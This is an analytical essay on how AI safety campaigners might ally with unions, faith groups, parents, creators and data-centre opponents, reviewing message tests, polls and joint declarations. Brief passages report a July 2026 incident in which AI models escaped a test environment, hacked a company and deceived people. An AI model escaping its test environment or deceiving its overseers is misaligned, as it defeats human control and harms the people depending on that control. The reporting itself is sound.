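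However, the usual remedies are narrower. Age limits for chatbots, parental controls and rules about how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager apply to products on sale, so a developer could meet them all while training a far more capable model. Liability law reaches further. If companies must pay for foreseeable harm, a precedent from a case about a child might later apply to other kinds of damage.

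**Faith bodies.** Two religious organisations signed the People's AI Action Plan, which promises "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". The United Church of Christ's Media Justice Ministry works on fair access to communications. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility organises investors, many of them religious, to use their shareholdings to press companies, and it can put questions directly to company boards. Religious bodies also bring their congregations to a coalition.

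Many religious people already believe that humans should not hand moral decisions to machines, so the idea of keeping humans in control needs little explanation. But they may object to a machine that imitates a priest or a friend as strongly as to one that threatens to kill everyone, and an AI safety group may not want to treat those concerns as equal. Shareholder pressure is limited because investors who want a company to behave better usually also want it to survive.

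Consumer and civil liberties groups want disclosure, independent audits and someone to hold responsible when a system does damage, all of which would also be useful against advanced-AI risk. In Public Citizen's announcement *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, J.B. Branch, the group's advocate for holding big technology companies to account, asked for "rules and accountability". Groups like his employ lawyers who can draft a bill, sue over a breach and answer an agency's consultation.

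Anti-monopoly groups and campaigners who want to limit advanced AI both dislike the power of the biggest companies, but their remedies conflict. In *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, asks the government to break up concentrated power in the AI industry and guarantee businesses fair access to computing power. This would create more competitors. Campaigners who want to limit advanced AI often hope to hold back all developers by restricting computing power, and a regulator can watch a few developers more easily than many.

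**Conservative family organisations** are absent from the launch list, as might be expected of a coalition formed to oppose a Republican president. Some conservatives did have the same opponents, however. The Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project both opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI laws, partly because states were using them to protect children. Groups like these can speak to Republican legislators who would ignore a letter from Public Citizen.

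Conservative organisations and AI safety campaigners can agree that technology companies should not decide the future of the family or of humanity. Organisations that distrust international bodies are harder to persuade to support a treaty, which is PauseAI's main demand. An AI group that wants allies on both the left and the right may do better to sign separate letters with each than to ask conservatives to endorse the People's AI Action Plan.

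**Online creators.** Team Human, a campaign by YouTube creators, asks directly for what AI safety groups want. Creators and their viewers use its sign-up page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, to "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". Their proposals include tracking the specialised chips that train advanced AI and creating an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The form has a postcode field so that signatures can go to each signatory's own representative.

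The creators advertise a combined audience of more than 300 million subscribers, but this figure counts a viewer once for each channel they follow. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the total. Many subscribers live outside the United States and the European Union or are too young to vote. Even so, if one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the campaign would have 300,000 signatures, a thousand times the turnout at the London march in February 2026.

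Creators signed Team Human's one-sentence statement for different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole signed mainly to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. The campaign itself describes problems ranging from scams and fake artists to human extinction. Unlike the People's AI Action Plan, Team Human has turned these worries into one demand about advanced AI. Its signatories are individuals, who can join without consulting a board or members but can lose interest just as easily.

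| Ally | What it asks for | What it brings | Where it meets the control of advanced AI | Where it departs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Tested AI that does not replace or endanger people | Members, lobbyists, local branches | Testing before use | A good contract may be enough |
| Artists and performers | Consent, credit and pay | Fame, bargaining experience | Limits on what companies may take | Licensing would settle the dispute |
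| Parents' groups | Safe products for children | Moral standing, access to both parties | Proof of safety, liability | Covers products, not development |
| Faith bodies | AI that serves human well-being | Congregations, shareholdings | Human responsibility for decisions | Many moral concerns besides catastrophe |
| Consumer and civil liberties groups | Accountability, open markets | Legal and policy staff | Audits and disclosure | May want wider access to computing power |
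| Conservative family groups | Freedom for states to protect children | Republican legislators | Distrust of technology companies | May resist a treaty |
| Online creators | A global slowdown | Very large audiences | Same demand | Varied motives, loose commitment |
| Data-centre opponents | No data centre here, or strict terms | Local voters, planning fights | Limits on computing capacity | Satisfied if the site moves |

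### The fight over data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, among other uses. They need a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and Americans have organised against them on a far larger scale than any AI safety group has achieved. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, in 49 states. Between January and March, these groups collected more than 235,000 petition signatures. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that quarter, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025.

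The second quarter was quieter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cites Data Center Watch's figures of 45 disrupted projects, worth $68 billion, and 843 groups for April to June. The number of groups had almost stopped growing after doubling in the previous quarter. But the disrupted projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months, and one petition against a proposal in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

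These numbers come from Data Center Watch, which has a commercial interest in the subject seeming important. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells detailed reports on the political risks facing data-centre projects. The current version of its first-quarter summary gives no counts to support its claim that the number of groups more than doubled. Its "blocked or delayed" total for the second quarter includes projects that may yet go ahead, but the headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, describes them all as blocked.

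The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) raised a more basic problem with Data Center Watch's first report, which had found 142 groups in 24 states. Analysts compiled the report with the help of large language models and did not attribute every cancellation or suspension to protesters. Permits and changes in regulation held up many projects, and several large ones on the list met no local opposition. In those cases the company withdrew its proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. If later reports count the same way, the dollar totals overstate both the power of the protesters and the amount of construction they prevented.

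Election results are easier to verify. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for developments that included data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, agrees on the overall result but classifies the bans differently, naming five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, whereas Bonatesta counts three full bans in the state.

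The question was already on the ballot in these places, so they do not represent the whole country, and a vote on a data centre does not show how people choose a senator. In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections. Candidates have nevertheless noticed it. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat in November, made data centres central to his campaign, and an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more.

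### What the opponents want

Most residents want to keep their bills down and protect their water and surroundings. Trapnell lists worries about electricity and water demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local utilities. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said that customers, not the developer, pay when a utility has to improve its infrastructure. These complaints give opponents a specific target and a council meeting date to work towards.

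Some people are also angry about who benefits from data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, who says that rural voters linked their schools closing to the billions that the same politicians were giving to data centres. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) found that some opponents also fear that AI will take jobs and that large technology companies are gaining too much power over human affairs. The fear about companies' power is usually the closest that local campaigns come to advanced-AI risk.

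A neighbourhood dispute can feed a national coalition, as happened in Memphis. Residents there, who already face a high cancer risk, feared that gas turbines at xAI's data centre would make the air worse. A community organisation began its own pollution monitoring, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued the company. Memphis Community Against Pollution also signed the People's AI Action Plan. At the plan's launch, the group's director, KeShaun Pearson, complained of a future in which humanity was "a footnote to technical advancement". A PauseAI volunteer could use the same words about superintelligence, but Pearson was talking about pollution and exploitation.

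### Does stopping a site slow advanced AI?

Whether a council's refusal to allow a data centre reduces the country's computing capacity depends on what the developer does next. The developer can still use the chips it has ordered at another site. If another county has enough power and will accept the building, the company loses some months and some money, and the country ends up with the same computing capacity in a different place. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same air and water. It concludes that local bans need a national ban to back them up.

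Local governments have begun to plan for data centre proposals. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, although no company had proposed a site. Each moratorium leaves developers with fewer places to build. But some state governments are speeding up permits and limiting the grounds on which a municipality can refuse them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

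Opposition would slow AI nationally if it closed suitable sites faster than developers could find others. The second-quarter figures suggest this is possible, since a company that expects half of its large projects to face trouble has to apply in more places, offer better terms and wait longer. TechSpot describes local resistance as a constraint on the industry's expansion. But Uko reports that investment in data centres was still rising and on course for $32 trillion by 2050, and Brookings expects moratoriums to have no effect on the national momentum behind projects already under way. At least 100 localities had approved a moratorium by July 2026, but the United States has thousands of counties.

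Even a real shortage of computing power might not limit the most dangerous work. AI companies use data centres to serve ordinary customers as well as to train new models, and a company short of capacity could raise prices or limit its services before it gave up training its next frontier model. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry body, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". McNeill was arguing against the policy, but if McNeill is right, the public would feel the shortage sooner than researchers would.

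A halt across a whole state or country would be harder for developers to avoid. In 2026 New York became the first state to impose one, when the governor paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project that had local support. Developers can still build in other states, and if the whole United States halted construction, they could look abroad, where opposition is also growing.

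In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Mother Jones (2026) contrasts it with state bills that deal only with the environment and local communities, and Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls Sanders one of the few politicians to base such a proposal on AI safety. The bill is a rare proposal that both people worried about water bills and people worried about extinction could support.

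The bill has won little support in Congress, and AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to back it. Critics argue that a halt in one country would delay the most capable models by months at best, and that backing the bill would tie their cause to weak claims about water use and to the politics of the left. The objection about left-wing politics is less convincing than it was, because both Republican and Democratic states have restricted data centres, and Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, told the Inquirer that if the White House failed to get its own limited rules through, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

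An AI group that joins a local campaign over a data centre's water use doesn't need to pretend that water is its own motive. It can help residents ask what the site is for, which company will use it, and whether that company publishes its safety tests. Residents may well welcome the help but stop campaigning once the developer leaves town. Before putting months into such a campaign, an AI group should ask whether its new allies would also sign a request for rules that apply wherever the developer goes, such as a state law on disclosure.

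## Which AI concerns move people to act

A coalition gains little from a partner whose members never sign petitions, phone politicians or turn up to events. Whether members act depends partly on framing, which means choosing what to emphasise about who suffers from an issue, who is to blame and what would put it right. Suppose a company releases a powerful model after two weeks of testing. A nurses' union can present this as a danger to patients, a parents' group as an experiment on children, and PauseAI as a step towards a system that nobody can switch off. All three framings could support the same law on testing.

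Frame bridging means linking two compatible descriptions that people have not yet connected. In a coalition, it usually starts from a concern the partner already has. A PauseAI speaker at a nurses' union meeting might begin with software that a hospital bought without proper trials, then explain that the developers of the most capable models also decide for themselves when a product is safe. The nurses would not have to give up their own concerns, such as staffing. The link is weaker for some other concerns, such as a data centre's water use, which has little to do with extinction.

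In 2025 few people had made such links. A member of the British research group Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025), an online magazine about protest, that grievances about AI "remain fragmented and largely under the radar". Campaigners on present harms want to connect these grievances by presenting AI as something "affecting people's material lives" rather than as an abstract matter of technology, a call quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. Several researchers have since tested which concerns are most likely to move people to act.

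### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran the most direct test of which AI concerns move people to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The Lab had preregistered the trial, committing to a plan before it collected the data. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results. Environmental harms scored highest on the Lab's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

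The Lab had described its plans in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. It proposed eight versions of the survey, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It planned to measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

The index gives 100 to the harm that did best and scores the others relative to it, so extinction's 14 does not mean that the text about extinction moved 14% of its readers. Suppose, for example, that 24% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 25% after reading about extinction and 31% after reading about the environment. The gains are 1 and 7 percentage points. If the index compares gains, extinction scores one seventh of 100, or 14, although the gap between the two texts is only six people in every hundred.

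If the Lab kept to eight conditions of equal size, each had about 430 people, and chance alone might produce a gap of up to about six percentage points between the signature rates of two groups. A willingness scale can detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no signature can. Still, a campaign should not rely much on the order of harms that scored close together.

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the most encouraging result in the trial, because people often tell researchers they will act and then do nothing. But the figure pools all participants, so it cannot show which harm led people to sign.

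Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also readier to act when the harm was happening now and when they felt concern for others. The Lab assigned participants a subject to read about, not an emotion, so the angry ones may already have been readier to act. The link between anger and action also may not hold for petitions. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* covers nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 change.org petitions. Outrage was associated with wider sharing but not with more signatures.

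The Lab's founder, James Özden, worked with Extinction Rebellion, and a climate fund is among its donors, so its staff may have preferred a result that put the environment first. Randomisation and preregistration limit how far such a preference could affect the result. Timing may matter more, because the ranking might have been different in another week. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers when the scandal over fake nude images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at its height.

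### The American message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly picked messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

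Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the percentage of times people pick it as best minus the percentage of times they pick it as worst. If 100 people see a message in a set of four, and 40 pick it as best and 15 as worst, it scores +25. The method stops people from praising every message equally, but it cannot show whether any message is good enough to make someone act, because one of the six themes has to come last even if they all work.

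Jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children did almost equally well. Extinction came last.

| Harm | British trial (top harm = 100) | American message test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | First of six |
| Children | Not tested separately | Second of six |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested separately |
| Human extinction | 14, the lowest | Last of six |

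Each study left out the concern that competed most strongly with jobs in the other, so together they don't show whether an AI group should approach environmental campaigners or parents first. Extinction ranked low in both, but the paper's abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest theme "across all demographics". It came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

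Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted biological attack would also be a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, but people can picture a weapon and someone using it. These results suggest that the public will listen to some warnings of disaster, and they give AI groups a subject to raise with conservatives.

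Wording also affected the scores. One message about mental health, in which AI was "a good therapist" until it made someone doubt reality, scored so low that it pulled down the average for its theme. The extinction theme also had only three messages, so better wording might have raised its score.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. When something reminds them of it, they tend to dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe.
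- People underestimate exponential growth. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development therefore seems unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Another possibility is that the extinction messages were less vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did, and vividness explained the difference. Such stories are easy to write about one child or one dismissed worker, but hard to write about extinction because it has eight billion victims.

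The researchers also have a stake in the answer, because a finding that the right message makes a large difference is good for organisations that design messages. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, and Bhambra, another of the four, works for the campaign agency Blue State. But they are not hostile to the people whose message came last. Seismic endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, and the paper describes popular anger about jobs and children as a route to rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

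People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions are well placed to change that because they exist to turn individual problems at work into collective demands, but an AI group recruiting through them cannot assume that worried workers are already looking for a campaign to join.

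### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* shared the worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this worry the "distraction hypothesis" and tests it in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

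In one experiment, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about the immediate harms. A union can therefore ally with PauseAI without much fear that its members will become less concerned about their jobs.

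Attention is scarcer in a legislature than among the public. A committee may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Fidutam's 2023 complaint to the Senate was about money, which a survey of newspaper readers cannot test. Reassuring evidence about public opinion does not address such worries, so allies who fear losing out in these ways need to agree on who speaks when they meet a senator and which request comes first.

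Messages about AI's present harms may reduce concern about extinction more than messages about extinction reduce concern about present harms. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how people think about social issues, advises campaigners on how to talk about AI and bias. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI has no awareness and that humans choose its data, design and uses. In interviews and focus groups, this explanation reassured people who had argued that AI could one day "take over".

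This reassurance helps the institute because it frees people to think about discrimination and regulation. It is a problem for PauseAI, because a partner that follows the advice will calm the people PauseAI wants to alarm. The definition also gives weaker grounds for reassurance than listeners may suppose, since a system does not need awareness to escape from a test environment or help someone make a weapon. PauseAI could still share the institute's point about human involvement. If people decide at every stage what to build, they are responsible for the bias in a hiring tool, and they can also decide not to build a superintelligence.

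The experiments behind this advice are older than its publication date suggests. According to its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute ran three survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults in total, between July 2022 and March 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions about how AI works and which policies they supported. The results can help a civil rights group explain a biased algorithm. They cannot show whether concern about bias moves people more than concern about jobs, children or extinction, because every message was about what AI is or about bias in it.

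### Opinion since the summer of 2026

The British trial and the American message test both took place before the events of summer 2026. The test-environment escape that one Team Human creator cited happened in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Within days, another researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slowdown.

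Sources already disagreed about the trend in public opinion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at the foundation, say this concern held steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's survey among others. The two accounts probably rest on different survey questions, and neither reliably shows that warnings of catastrophe had backfired.

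Later polls found higher figures. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Common Dreams reported 63% by mid-September 2026 (*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026), and International Business Times reported almost three in four two weeks later (*Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). These figures do not form a single series, because someone can believe that AI could threaten human survival without thinking it likely to destroy humanity. Some increase is plausible after the events of that September, but its size is unknown.

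A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, is more useful to coalitions because it asked about several concerns at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, and that people across party lines were worried. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also notes. If 80% hold each view, at least 60% must hold both. A union and an AI safety group would therefore be addressing a majority that already agrees with both of them, and their task is to connect the two concerns.

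People can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Public concern had grown by November 2026, but Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, still thought the issue "isn't yet extremely important" to the majorities who say AI is moving too fast. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take up careers in AI safety. Some people respond to their worries by privately using AI less, which doesn't bring their concerns to legislators. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 42% of 2,055 British adults said they deliberately limited how much they used AI, mostly over privacy and security.

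There are signs that catastrophe has become easier to talk about. Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to rate messages as they heard them. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, harm to children, data centres and privacy. It then described the July incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and deceived people, and ended with future catastrophes. This is an example of frame bridging, because the message used a real event to connect current problems to future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and a good reaction to a message doesn't show that people will act on it.

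Trippenbach and colleagues' own theory would predict the change. To explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved audiences when warnings about AI did not, they argue that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The July incident was tiny by comparison, but it gave people a real event to think of when they hear that an AI system might escape human control.

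A Care2 online petition from the autumn also supports this. *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* opens with the claim that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030, and asks Congress for binding safety legislation. It had 29,455 signatures by late October, far fewer than the Tennessee petition against a data centre but about a hundred times the turnout at the London march. Care2 is an established petition site with its own audience, and signing online takes less effort than marching, so the petition shows only that an extinction message can collect signatures when the subject is in the news.

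### From a signature to a coalition

These experiments measured opinions, choices or signatures soon after someone had read a short text, and none followed people into a campaign. The effect may have worn off by the following week. A coalition needs people who will still come to meetings after a bill has been stuck in committee for six months. Friends, habit and a sense of being useful may do more to keep them coming than the message that first caught their attention. Social Change Lab itself listed, in its appeal on Manifund, the risk that messages that work in controlled settings would fail in real campaigns.

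It is also hard to tell from a signature which policy the signatory wants. Someone who signs a petition for AI regulation out of anger about electricity bills may want developers to pay for power lines and have no view on a treaty. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a spillover, in which public anger about one harm leads to rules that also cover others. After a teenager's suicide, for instance, legislators could require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, but they could also settle for age limits on chatbots. The researchers accept that spillover depends on campaigners asking for the broader rules.

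The LessWrong essay cites the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, as a precedent. Her father campaigned against harmful content on Instagram and helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content that harmed her. But the law stayed within one subject, the duties of online platforms. A campaign that starts with chatbots and aims for limits on training frontier models would have to move into other subjects, which its original supporters may never have considered. Some campaigners also object that leading with milder harms misleads the public about the real danger.

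Opinion research can help a group decide whom to approach. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 segments by attitude, and Trippenbach and colleagues identify two as especially easy to mobilise. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries surveyed, use AI eagerly and often have technical office jobs that they fear losing. The "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and more affluent, sign petitions, and worry about climate change and AI in warfare. Possible partners are professional associations and white-collar unions for the first segment, and environmental and peace organisations for the second, since their members already think about dangers to the whole world.

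Organisations consider more than public opinion when deciding whether to join a coalition. A union's officers have to think about its contracts, affiliates and other allies, so a message that moves a random sample of adults may not move them. Evidence from their own members might persuade them more. A union and an AI group could randomly split the union's mailing list into thirds and send each third a different email. One would open with jobs, one would open with jobs and move on to loss of control, and one would open with extinction. All three would ask for the same specific law. The partners could then count how many people in each group signed and, more usefully, how many came to a meeting two months later.

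## Writing a demand that different groups can sign

Organisations that want to campaign together need a text they can all sign. Precise wording gives a legislator more to act on than vague wording does, but it also gives each potential signatory more to object to. Three American texts from 2025 and 2026 show different ways of balancing the two.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Letter to Senate leaders |
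|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Length | One sentence of 30 words | About 800 words, with 33 principles | About 500 words, with three main requests |
| Request | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Human control of AI, plus rules on monopolies, children, privacy and liability | Binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits, no loss of state powers |
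| Signatures | 71,390 by July 2026 | 908 individuals and 313 organisations by December 2026 | 20 organisations and 5 individuals |
| Left open | Who decides when the conditions hold | Which principles matter most | Which agency acts, on which models, with what penalties |

### One sentence on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until its development has "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories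 that autumn. The total on the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page includes 5,000 signatures that Ekō, an online campaign group, collected for the same petition.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk named extinction and asked only that the world make reducing that risk a priority. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The 2025 sentence asks for a prohibition, and the institute announced none of those company heads as signatories. The 2025 sentence also names no danger, so people who had never worried about extinction could sign it. A paragraph above it lists possible concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and extinction, and a signatory can hold any of them.

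*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), by the institute's communications manager, collects comments from signatories that show how far their reasons differ. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights and inequality. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by "superintelligence". A company could stop doing all of this and still build a system that greatly exceeds human ability.

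Signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said in the same release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Someone who shares Russell's reading might welcome a licensing law with demanding safety tests, but someone who wants a ban might see it as permission to build superintelligence.

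### How the Declaration came about

The Pro-Human AI Declaration took longer to write, and more organisations helped write it. The fullest account is The Verge's report, Nguyen (2026), *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. Tegmark spent months talking to leaders outside the AI world, among them Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). She found that the institute's views resembled her union's guardrails for AI in schools. The institute tested the idea of a mixed gathering at a meeting in Manhattan. According to the institute's launch release, Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the participants wrote the text at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

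About 90 people attended the New Orleans meeting, and none knew who else was invited until they arrived. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the event's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives 26 to 28 January 2026. Ekō's sign-up page, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), dates the declaration to 28 January, which fits the later dates. The event page lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, PauseAI US and several parents' groups.

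The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the institute had done the opposite, gathering AI researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests, because of their size and funding, had come to dominate other events. Keeping companies out made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody at the meeting had to say which principles a developer could follow.

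Participants voted on each position, and the least popular one in the Declaration won 94% approval. If all 90 people voted, about five did not approve it. However, the figure covers only positions that reached the final text, so it does not show how much the organisers or the earlier workshops had already removed. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text mentions only weapons of mass destruction.

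The coalition voted on the principles, but the Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble, and its draft was published unchanged. The preamble connects the principles by describing a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as published has 33 principles, which matches the institute's count. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The text on the event page also has 34 entries, because it lists one principle in two different parts. That principle, "Capability Honesty", requires companies to describe honestly what their systems can and cannot do.

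When the Declaration launched on 4 March 2026, its supporters included AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen. AFT and Public Citizen had also signed the People's AI Action Plan the year before, but no prominent AI safety group was listed as a signatory to that plan. PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode did sign the Declaration. Attending the meeting did not commit an organisation to sign, and neither the ACLU nor the Heritage Foundation was among the organisations listed in April.

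The Declaration has gained signatures since, but not all of them carry political weight. The April list, on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes a photography business and a German research network on extraterrestrial intelligence, and several names appear twice. One later signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division. His signature could mean that the Declaration has begun to persuade the industry, or that its principles are loose enough for an AI executive to accept.

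### What voters made of the principles

The institute polled 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, about three weeks after New Orleans. This was too late to shape the text, but the poll could help promote it. Press accounts give different figures because the poll asked three kinds of question. Readers can separate them using the raw results, Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026).

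Respondents first chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, 10% preferred fast development with few rules, and 10% were unsure. Nguyen's figures of 80% for the most popular principle and 69% for the least popular come from these pairs, each of which combines several principles.

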